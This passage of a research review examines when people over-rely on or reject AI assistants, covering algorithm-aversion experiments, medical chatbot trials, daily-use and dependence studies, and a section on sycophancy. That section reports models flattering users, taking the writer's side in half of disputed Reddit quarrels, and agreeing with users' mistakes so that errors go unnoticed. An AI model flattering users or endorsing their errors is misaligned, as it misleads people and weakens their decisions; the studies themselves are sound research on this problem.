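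These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate using an assistant from understanding it. Peter can find his assistant easy to use without knowing that it can present invented facts in the same tone as real ones. He would score high on effort expectancy and low on AI literacy. An engineer who builds such systems would give the assistant the same rating for ease of use, but would know more about how it fails.

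*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a review, also reports that AI literacy tends to reduce trust when people can't see how a system reaches its answers. In one study it covers, people with more general digital literacy trusted medical AI more, while people with more AI literacy trusted it less. Peter's daughter might conclude that he needs lessons in AI as well as in using his tablet.

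The same review describes a more complicated pattern for familiarity with AI. Novices tend to reject its advice, people with moderate knowledge have the best-calibrated trust, and very heavy users may over-rely on it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the least knowledgeable people are the most receptive. Being receptive to AI, being familiar with it and understanding how it works are different things, so findings about one may not apply to the others. In the UK trial, for example, people with more chatbot experience tended to follow more advice, but they didn't necessarily understand chatbots better.

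Pitts and colleagues gave 50 computing students 14 programming problems, each with a suggestion from a chatbot, and put mistakes into six of the suggestions. The students had reported their AI literacy and programming knowledge beforehand, and neither was significantly correlated with accepting the wrong suggestions. Students who reported knowing more about programming rejected fewer of the right suggestions (a correlation of −0.44) and made better use of the suggestions overall. However, with 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate protective effect of either kind of knowledge.

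A study of radiologists gives clearer evidence of the value of knowing the subject, although it didn't involve a chat assistant. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

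Experience helped a good deal, but the experts still lost more than a third of their accuracy. The run of ten correct suggestions resembles Peter's situation. His assistant has been right about bus times and recipes for months, and he doesn't have years of training to rely on when it is wrong about pills.

### Older adults and a chatbot's arguments

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues at Kobe University in Japan tested whether a chatbot could argue people out of a moral judgment (*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, 2026). They recruited 56 students (average age 21) and 74 older adults (average age 74). Each person considered two dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one, they can pull a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, they can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge.

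Participants gave their judgment, watched a recording of ChatGPT producing arguments for the opposite view, read the arguments aloud and judged again. In the switch dilemma, 39 percent of the older adults and 23 percent of the students reversed their judgment. In the footbridge dilemma, 41 percent of the older adults and 32 percent of the students did.

The difference between the age groups fell just short of statistical significance. If age had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 8 times in 100. In the switch dilemma, older adults did move significantly further along the six-point scale than students, but not in the footbridge dilemma.

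Participants had also taken a standard intelligence test. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults who reversed their judgment had lower scores on nine of the test's ten parts than those who kept theirs. The switch dilemma showed no such difference, and neither dilemma did among the students. One significant result in four comparisons is suggestive at best, particularly because the researchers hadn't registered their predictions in advance. The scores were lower relative to a sample whose average IQ was about 116, and nobody in the study had dementia, so the experiment provides little evidence about people with serious memory problems.

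These dilemmas have no agreed answer, so none of the reversals belongs in any of the four cells of right and wrong advice. A person who changes her mind after hearing a good argument may be right to do so. The experiment measures susceptibility, meaning how readily people change their minds when a chatbot argues against their view. The chatbot argued against pulling the switch to people who would have pulled it, and for pulling it to people who wouldn't. If one of those judgments is correct, the chatbot led some people towards it and others away from it. People who are this easily moved could be vulnerable to a wrong answer about pills, but it would take a study of pills to establish that.

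Some of the reversals may not have been due to the arguments. Everyone received a counterargument, so we can't tell how many people would have changed their answer if the researchers had just asked them again. No one heard the same arguments from a human, either. Age was also confounded with experience, since 84 percent of the students had used a chatbot before but only 12 percent of the older adults had. The older adults may have found the chatbot more impressive because it was new to them.

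Trust in AI did not predict who reversed their judgment, unlike in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Lower confidence in the first judgment predicted reversal in the switch dilemma, and finding the judgment difficult predicted it in both dilemmas. People may rely on their trust in a machine when it gives them the answer to a puzzle, but weigh its moral arguments on their merits. Alternatively, the general questions about AI, such as whether it "generally produces correct results", may have been too loosely related to the trolley dilemmas.

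In the UK trial, by contrast, younger people followed more of the advice than older people. Its participants had signed up to an online panel, so the older ones were probably comfortable with computers. Participants were also deciding about their own lives instead of answering a stranger in a laboratory. Together, the two studies give little support to a general rule that older people are easier to persuade.

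The same laboratory found a clear benefit for older adults, apparently in the same 130 people. In *Generative AI Compensates for Age-Related Cognitive Decline in Decision Making* (2025), Ishibashi, Tamura and colleagues asked participants to choose one song for a road trip and another for a spacecraft journey. In the first round, participants listed as many songs as they could remember and picked one. In the second round, GPT-4o suggested five songs based on their tastes.

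Both age groups found it easier to choose with the suggestions. When they worked from memory, older adults with lower test scores found the road-trip choice harder than those with higher scores (a correlation of −0.29). With the suggestions, this link was no longer significant. Satisfaction with the chosen song didn't change. The round with AI always came second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

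Choosing a song is close to an ideal use of an assistant. The researchers typed the requests, which removed nearly all the effort of using it, and each suggestion came with a link to a video. A participant could listen to the song, and she was the best judge of whether she liked it. The assistant can therefore help someone who struggles to remember the options but can still choose between them. If Peter asked it about pills, producing an answer would be the easy part, and he would still have to judge whether the answer was right.

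### The missing test of UTAUT2

No published study seems to measure UTAUT2's predictors and then record whether the same people accept answers known to be wrong. Provine measured the predictors with a UTAUT2 questionnaire adapted to AI, and found that personality added nothing meaningful to its prediction of people's intentions. However, his outcome was what people said they would do in imagined situations.

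Pitts and colleagues come close to testing whether UTAUT2 predicts over-reliance, because they observed over-reliance directly and surveyed the students before and after. They didn't use the UTAUT2 scales, but their initial questions about trust covered whether AI is dependable and reliable for coding, which overlaps with performance expectancy. Neither those answers nor worries about incorrect advice predicted which students would accept the wrong suggestions, although one might expect worried students to look out for them.

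Trust in the chatbot after the task correlated with over-reliance (0.44), as did satisfaction with it (0.35). Pitts and colleagues suggest a "false-confidence loop", in which each suggestion a student accepts increases trust and makes the next one easier to accept. Correlations can't establish this loop. The simplest explanation involves only the first step, from acceptance to trust, because a student who doesn't notice a mistake has no reason to be dissatisfied with the chatbot.

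To be useful for finding people at risk of over-reliance, an acceptance survey has to identify them before they use the AI. Shaw and Nave measured trust only after the puzzles, so their strong result doesn't show that they could have identified these people in advance. An attempt to do so in the study of students failed, but that study had only 50 participants.

A survey given afterwards could even be misleading. The more satisfied programming students tended to accept more of the planted errors, so a survey of satisfaction alone would have made them look like the chatbot's most successful users.

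## Experiments in which people reject good AI advice

Margaret rejects AI assistants by never opening one, as many older adults do. Someone who uses an assistant every day can still reject a correct answer from it. Suppose the assistant tells Walter that the library is open on a bank holiday, and he walks there and finds it shut. The next day it correctly warns him not to take his new pill with grapefruit juice, and he ignores the warning. This is under-reliance, and its cause differs from Margaret's, because Walter has used the assistant and seen it make a mistake.

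### Algorithm aversion

The best-known experiments in which people rejected good advice used statistical models rather than chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as a business school's admissions officer. They used eight facts about each former applicant, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how the student had ranked among classmates. A model also made predictions from the same facts. One group first watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the true results. Another group made 15 predictions of their own, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students, earning a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the true rank.

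People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, although it predicted better than they did. This also happened when people ranked American states by airline passengers, a task on which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and when the alternative was another participant's predictions. Of the people who saw both sets of predictions, 83 percent saw the model predict more accurately. Even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that tested it.

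Choosing their own predictions over the model's cost people money. In the first experiment, they would have earned an average of $1.78 by using the model's predictions and $1.38 by using their own. In the airline experiments, they would have earned over a third less with their own predictions than with the model's.

But $1.78 out of a possible $10 also means the model was rarely right. The table compares people's guesses in the first experiment with the actual success rates, which are worked out from the bonuses.

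| | Model within five percentiles | Own predictions within five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Guess by people who had seen neither | 47% | 37% |
| Guess by people who had seen both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual | 18% | 14% |

People who had seen the predictions made more realistic guesses about the model, so in one sense their trust was better calibrated. On average, they thought the model was slightly more accurate than they were. Yet across the experiments, people who had seen the model perform mostly bet on the human.

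These participants decided once whether to use the adviser, before seeing any of the ten predictions that counted, whereas Walter rejected a specific answer. Someone might well refuse to hand over ten decisions in advance but still follow most of the advice if they could see it first.

### Algorithm appreciation

In the experiments of Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, people could look first. They made an estimate, saw some advice and then revised their estimate if they wished. The usual measure for this design is:

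Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A person's weight on advice is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it. If Joan guesses that a parcel weighs 2 kilograms, is advised that it weighs 3 and settles on 2.5, her weight on advice is 0.5. People followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, both when making estimates from a picture and when forecasting which songs would be popular and who would be attracted to whom.

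The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who hadn't seen the model perform were also more confident in it than in the human. Both teams also found people less willing to choose the algorithm over their own judgment than over another person's. The chance to compromise probably matters too. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

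Logg and colleagues also tested professionals who make forecasts regularly. These professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Their expertise seems to have made them resist good advice, although knowing the subject had helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions.

### Capability and personal treatment

The 2025 meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* draws on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants to explain when people prefer AI and when they prefer a human. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated each situation on how capable AI seems and how much the task calls for personal treatment. People preferred AI for jobs like forecasting a product's sales or estimating a painting's age. Jackson Lu, a co-author, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than a human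 and personal treatment seems unnecessary, and otherwise prefer the human.

Perceived capability is close to performance expectancy in UTAUT2, but it compares the AI with a person, while the UTAUT2 items measure only whether people think the technology helps. The model has no predictor for personal treatment. Joan could give her assistant the highest rating for usefulness and still want her own doctor to look at a rash, because her doctor knows her history.

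The coders rated situations rather than the people in them. Their ratings may explain why people welcome AI in sales forecasting and resist it elsewhere, but they can't predict which of two patients will ignore the same correct advice. Preferring a human is a mistake only when the human is worse than the AI, so the preference by itself isn't under-reliance.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average preference against AI, of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI would be less favourable than a randomly chosen response to the alternative about 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. They argue that resistance depends on context, is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

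Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge claimed that people always prefer a human medical provider to an AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed their data and found that this was true only when the two had equal records. When people knew that the AI had performed better, they clearly preferred it. One would expect people to want personal treatment in medicine, so this suggests that a good enough record can outweigh that wish.

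### After a visible error

Recent experiments with AI assistants find less aversion than the early work suggests, though visible errors still reduce reliance. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), American adults answered two-option reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and the researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. After each conversation, people learned the right answer. The adviser was right on either all or half of the first four questions, and always disagreed with the person on the fifth.

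GPT-5 changed people's answers to the fifth question 90 percent of the time after a perfect record and 55 percent of the time after a mixed one. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Errors therefore seem to have reduced GPT-5's influence more than the human advisers', as in the 2015 experiments. But about half of the people with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI, so a special intolerance of machines does not explain the result well. GPT-5 also wrote messages about four times as long, and a knowledgeable adviser may have had more credibility to lose. On questions with two options, an adviser who is right half the time is no better than guessing, so people had good reason to discount the advice.

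On the fifth question, GPT-5 failed to persuade 22 percent of people when it argued for the right answer, and persuaded 63 percent when it argued for the wrong one. These people had started out about 90 percent confident in the opposite answer, so the 22 percent is probably higher than it would be for everyday questions. Even so, over-reliance was nearly three times as common as under-reliance.

People also have to find out about an assistant's errors before they trust it less. In an earlier experiment, Jones and colleagues withheld the right answers, and an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded people about as often as one that had been right four times (89 and 90 percent). Walter discovered the error about the library because he found the door locked, and he would have trusted the assistant as much as before if he had stayed at home.

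Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how seeing an AI tool make errors affects what people will pay to use it. They showed 577 American adults the tool attempting ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Someone who expected the same success rate and didn't mind risk would bid 50 cents multiplied by that rate.

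| Errors seen in ten attempts | Bid implied by the success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

Bids fell by six cents when, by the calculation, they should have fallen by 20. People undervalued the nearly reliable tool by far more than the unreliable one, as one would expect if they tracked a tool's record only loosely. They may have bid too little partly because they were wary of losing money or doubted the prompts they had to write themselves.

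Neither experiment isolates a single error. Everyone in the diagram study saw at least one, and the mixed advisers made two. A survey, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), comes a little closer. In it, 49 percent of respondents said their experience of invented answers had left their trust unchanged, 20 percent reported a minor drop and 31 percent a significant loss. Some of that last group hadn't known that language models make things up, and seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example. Another respondent had become "a bit suspicious" but used ChatGPT no less, so a measure of use would not have shown the change in trust.

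### Members of the public with medical questions

In a trial led by Andrew Bean at Oxford, nearly 1,300 people in Britain read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. They had to say what might be wrong and where to go for help. Some used a language model, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models alone identified the right condition in 94.9 percent of scenarios, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (University of Oxford, 2026) reports that participants using a model made no better decisions than the control group.

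It is tempting to blame the gap of at least 60 points on people who didn't trust the chatbot. To find out how much rejection could explain, we would need to know the share of conversations, *m*, in which the right condition came up at all. Assuming that people who named it got it from the chat:

Lost before the right condition came up = 94.9 − *m*

Lost afterwards = *m* − 34.5

| If the right condition came up in | Lost before | Lost afterwards |
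|---|---|---|
| 50% of conversations | 45 points | 15 points |
| 70% of conversations | 25 points | 35 points |
| 90% of conversations | 5 points | 55 points |

The values of *m* are illustrative. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) says that the models often brought up the correct condition partway through a conversation, but it was then missing from the final decision. The losses after that point were therefore probably substantial, but they give only an upper limit on how often people rejected the correct suggestion. Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) reports that people sometimes ignored the guidance, but also that they misunderstood it. The Oxford researchers found that replies often mixed good and bad information, which people struggled to tell apart. A person who picks the wrong condition from a chatbot's list has accepted one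 of its suggestions while rejecting another, so the choice is weak evidence of distrust.

Both the people and the models contributed to the earlier losses. People often didn't know what to tell the model, and slight changes in a question produced very different answers. The models in the trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, but newer ones have some of the same problems. In July 2026 Hua and colleagues gave three current models four opening messages of the kind patients write, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". In nine of the 12 runs, the model advised on home care before the patient had answered any questions. None of the models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or regular medicines, although the patient turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin. When the models were given a short instruction to ask questions first, none of the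 runs included home-care advice that early. The test used only four cases, each run once per model, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

People who know what to ask can do much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 medical students. Those with a language model found the correct top diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. The cases and models differ from Oxford's, so the two trials can't be compared directly, but the students clearly didn't reject most of the model's help.

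### Whether performance expectancy explains rejection

Performance expectancy explains much of the rejection if people answer the questionnaire after the error. In all four of the 2015 experiments that varied what people saw, lower confidence in the model, but not confidence in the human, statistically accounted for part of the fall in the number who chose the model. Pezzo and Beckstead's result is consistent with this, since telling people that the AI performs better was enough to reverse their preference.

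It doesn't explain everything, though. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. In another experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues made the task feel easier for some people by paying them for landing within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of five. Fewer of these people chose the model. They were about as confident in it as the others were (2.84 against 2.73 out of 5), but more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67). Similarly, in two of Jones and colleagues' experiments with chatbots, each extra ten points of confidence in a first answer cut the odds of switching to the assistant's answer by about a quarter. UTAUT2 has no question about whether people think they know better than the assistant.

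Predicting rejection from a survey taken beforehand is harder. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly chose which participants would watch the model, so an earlier survey would have produced about the same average scores in every group. It couldn't have predicted the difference between the groups, which came from what people saw next. It might still predict which people will give up on the assistant after seeing the same error.

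Performance expectancy measures how good people think an assistant is, but not how firmly they believe it. Suppose Peter and Walter both expect an assistant to be wrong 5 percent of the time, and give the same answers on the questionnaire. Peter has used it for months, and his belief has the weight of 100 answers, five of them wrong. Walter installed it last week, and his belief has the weight of ten answers, with half of one wrong. After one more wrong answer, Peter's estimate rises to 6 ÷ 101, or about 6 percent, and Walter's to 1.5 ÷ 11, or about 14 percent.

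UTAUT2 can distinguish experienced users from beginners because it includes experience as a moderator. This is probably the best argument for surveying people in advance, since a high score from an experienced user should fall less after an error than the same score from a beginner. But most researchers leave the moderators out. High expectations could also make people more disappointed when the AI makes mistakes. In one of the airline experiments, people who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six exactly right.

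The diagram experiment could help to settle this, because Anthis and colleagues asked participants about performance and effort expectancy, using questions based on UTAUT2's, before anyone saw an error. They used the answers as controls when estimating the effect of errors on bids, but didn't report how well the answers predicted the bids. When they asked the same questions again at the end, errors on easy diagrams had lowered performance expectancy more than errors on hard ones, yet the two groups' average bids differed by only about a cent, which was not statistically significant.

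## Trials of daily chatbot use, enjoyment and dependence

If any UTAUT2 factor can explain why people stop questioning an assistant, it is probably enjoyment or habit. Someone enjoying a chat has little reason to stop to check an answer, and someone who opens an app automatically may also accept its answers automatically. Trials that last for weeks are well suited to testing these guesses because enjoyment can wear off and habits take time to form.

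### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) ran a large early trial of daily chatbot use, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to one of three versions: text, a professional-sounding voice, or a warmer, more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned the type of conversation. Some people could discuss anything, some got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology.

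The trial's four main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Emotional dependence meant feeling distressed when apart from the chatbot and feeling a need for it. Problematic use meant excessive or compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

The version of the chatbot people were given affected how long they used it. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the professional voice and 6.16 with the expressive voice. Speaking and typing take different amounts of time, so the difference between text and voice is weak evidence about enjoyment. Comparing the two voices is fairer, and people spent 11 percent longer with the expressive one. UTAUT2 would predict roughly this if people found the expressive voice more fun.

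According to the revised paper, neither the version of the chatbot nor the type of conversation significantly changed any of the four outcomes. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, had reported that people using voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people using text. That analysis compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot, which partly undoes the randomisation because the voices themselves made people talk for longer. For example, six minutes a day is about average for people using the expressive voice, but someone who types for that long is keener than most of the text group.

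People who chose to use the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, socialised less, and had more problematic use. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's starting scores, but people whose month went badly for other reasons may have used the chatbot more as a result. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more emotionally dependent on it.

Emotional dependence was low early in the trial, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. With scores this low and only five minutes of use a day, the trial could easily have missed an effect confined to a small group of heavy users.

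### Two weeks without an assistant

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 625 American ChatGPT users agreed to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services and detected messages sent to ChatGPT from other devices. Most participants used AI mainly to get things done, and only about 3 percent of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

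Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group. If loneliness follows a bell curve, that would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The two-week group also met more people face to face. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking the assistant. The experiment gives some evidence that chatbot use increases loneliness, but 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out, against 14 percent of the two-week group, which makes the comparison less reliable.

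The effect on loneliness was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not for people who spent more time with AI each day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines, so giving it up changes more of their day. That may well be true, but account age measures experience, which is separate from habit in UTAUT2. People who signed up early may also differ from later users in other ways.

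To take part, people had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have excluded anyone who felt unable to go two weeks without it. Self-reports were also a problem. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group did, but ChatGPT records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in messages or time. Giving up AI may affect how people describe their use more than how much they use it.

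### Enjoying it less and wanting it more

UTAUT2 predicts that enjoyment and the intention to continue rise and fall together. Addiction researchers distinguish "liking" an experience from "wanting" it, because a gambler can go on craving a game he no longer enjoys. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether liking and wanting can also change separately in chatbot users. They made five versions of the open model Llama 3.1, from cold and formal to very warm, with different levels of relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, displays of emotion and claims of personal experience. They made these versions with a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait. They then had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for five to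 ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. The warmest version was less popular than a moderately warm one. Throughout the month, people found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful.

Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the same period, and rose faster with the warmer versions. People who had talked to those versions also ended the month more inclined to seek companionship from AI. This partly fits UTAUT2, since the warmer versions were still slightly more engaging at the end. The growing sadness fits less well, though most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access and may simply have found a last goodbye sadder than an ordinary one.

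Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. They found "signals of dependency formation", meaning more wanting and less liking, in 23 percent of people. That sounds alarming, but it is fewer than one would expect if liking and wanting were unrelated. Wanting rose in 68.2 percent of people and liking fell in 41.1 percent, so if the two were independent, the overlap would be:

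0.682 × 0.411 = 0.28, or 28 percent

On the whole, liking and wanting moved together, much as UTAUT2 assumes. The comparison between versions is better evidence, because the researchers assigned those at random. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more developed the pattern. The effect is small, but across hundreds of millions of users it could still involve a lot of people.

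UTAUT2 might measure some of this wanting as habit, because someone who wants a chatbot more but enjoys it less could agree with the habit items on addiction and compulsion even if they don't use it automatically.

### Assistants that agree too much

A sycophantic assistant flatters its users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts in which the forum had ruled against the writer. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of these posts.

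In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot designed to be either sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. They also rated its responses 9 percent higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

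The researchers couldn't check whether these judgments were right, because they heard only one side of each quarrel. In a separate experiment, 804 people read a dilemma in which the forum had found the writer at fault, then read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. The effect was twice as large, at about two points. But the reply that agreed with the forum was critical, so some of the difference may have come from criticism lowering people's opinion of themselves rather than flattery raising it.

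For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 American adults discussed things like ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where a chatbot's approval could do some harm. The trial included a neutral chatbot that took no side. The sycophantic version did not make people significantly more certain of their views than the neutral one did, but it left them more inclined to act on its advice, which was more self-focused than the advice from the other versions. They were also a little less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70).

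When another 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6 percent most wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose one of the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

The most direct evidence about wrong answers comes from *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), because its task had right answers. Novices used an assistant to help them fix faulty machine learning programs. Those with a highly sycophantic assistant held on to their misconceptions, relied on it too much and did poorly, and most didn't notice that it was sycophantic. People trust an assistant less when they see it make a mistake, but they don't see the mistake when they share it.

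*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) found that models trained to be warmer gave more incorrect answers than the original models, and that the increase was larger when users had stated a belief.

### What UTAUT2 would make of a flattering update

Suppose Peter's assistant gets an update that makes it friendlier and more agreeable. His enjoyment rises by half a standard deviation, and his ratings for usefulness and ease by a quarter each. With the coefficients from Hong Kong (0.23, 0.21 and 0.16), his predicted intention to keep using it changes by:

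(0.50 × 0.23) + (0.25 × 0.21) + (0.25 × 0.16) = 0.21 of a standard deviation

Suppose the update also raises the number of wrong answers he gets from 5 to 10 in 100. If he accepts them all, he will act on twice as many errors, while the model correctly predicts that he will like the product more and use it more. (The size of each change is invented.) This flaw is worse than a missing variable, because wrong answers would normally make an assistant seem less useful eventually, but when an assistant agrees with a user's mistake, the agreement that makes its answer wrong can also raise the user's opinion of it.

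Many experiments on over-reliance would miss this too, because they include only cases where the person and the machine disagree. If Peter wrongly believes his two pills are safe together and says so, a sycophantic assistant will agree with him. He hasn't switched to a wrong answer, so he wouldn't be counted as over-relying, even though he has missed a correction that a blunter assistant might have given him and is probably more confident than before. To detect this, researchers would have to compare him with someone who held the same mistaken belief but asked an assistant that wasn't sycophantic.

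### Frequent, automatic, attached or unchecked

Suppose Joan asks her AI assistant ten questions a day, opens it without thinking when she sits down with her tea, and would miss it if it disappeared. Her use is frequent and automatic, and she is emotionally attached, but she still rings the pharmacist about her pills. A man who tries an assistant once, out of curiosity, and takes the wrong pills because he didn't check its advice has none of these three traits.

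Questionnaires often don't distinguish between the four. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some scales of "AI dependence" may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence, such as a person's dependence on a calculator. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, describes research on a feeling of "incompleteness" when people can't reach an AI system, and on attachment that goes beyond the system's practical uses. But a programmer whose assistant goes down an hour before a deadline might also report feeling incomplete, even if he depends on it only for work.

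The amount of use also doesn't show whether a person enjoys a chatbot or depends on it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that, of two people who talk to a companion chatbot equally often, one may simply enjoy it while the other depends on it to cope with distress. Apparent affection may also be largely routine. Petrova (2025), in *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, reports on a study in which people's bonds with chatbots rested more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection.

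### Does habit lead to less checking?

Habit could plausibly lead people to rely on a chatbot even when the stakes are high. Someone who considers whether an answer is worth checking will check one about medication more carefully than one about a bus time, but someone acting out of habit may not consider it at all. In the UK trial of personal advice, people followed serious advice about as often as trivial advice, and experienced chatbot users followed more of it. Both results are compatible with habit, but the trial measured experience rather than automatic use, and it didn't record who checked the advice.

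Kirk and colleagues' trial contains a more suggestive result. They had some people discuss personal and emotional matters with the chatbot and others discuss British politics. Each week they asked about wanting to take problems to the chatbot, acting on its advice and using information from it. On this measure of reliance, the personal group scored 7 points higher than the politics group in the first week and 10 points higher in the fourth. Over the same month, the personal group's ratings of how helpful the conversations were fell relative to the politics group's. If people kept relying on a chatbot because it was useful, one would expect the gap in reliance to shrink.

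Still, this does not show that habit reduces checking. Conversations about politics contain little advice to act on, and the reliance score combines wanting to talk to the chatbot with doing what it suggests. The trial also does not show whether the advice was good. A direct test would measure how automatic people's use had become, then plant errors in the chatbot's answers and record who opened another source.

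Habit could also reduce over-reliance, if the habit is checking. Joan has rung the pharmacist about every new medicine for twenty years and now does it automatically. She may be safer than someone who decides each time whether to check and is sometimes in a hurry.

### Is it attachment or addiction?

A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* concludes that research has not yet shown that people form true attachments to AI or that AI addiction is a distinct disorder. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their co-authors checked 12 original studies of robots and chatbots against strict psychological definitions (Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

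In attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them for comfort in distress, feels secure enough because of them to explore the world, and is distressed when they are apart. Liking a chatbot or talking to it every night isn't attachment in this sense. Kirk and colleagues' main measure of attachment, sadness when a conversation ends, matches only the last of these four features. For addiction, the reviewers looked for loss of control, use that crowds out other parts of life, or use that continues despite real harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance doesn't by itself count as addiction.

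The distinctions matter because the same behaviour can look like help or harm. One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used the companion app Replika. Ninety percent reported loneliness, and 90 percent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. The chatbot might have comforted lonely students or kept them from finding friends.

The review also has weaknesses. The records of the original literature search did not survive, so the reviewers checked each study against published records, and they don't claim that the set is exhaustive. It covers work only up to 2025. The failure of twelve studies to show addiction also doesn't mean that nobody is addicted. Researchers at the University of British Columbia take the opposite view. They compared 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots, or feared they were, with six components of behavioural addiction,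 including conflict and relapse (UBC, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, 2026). Such posts can show that some people are in serious difficulty, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

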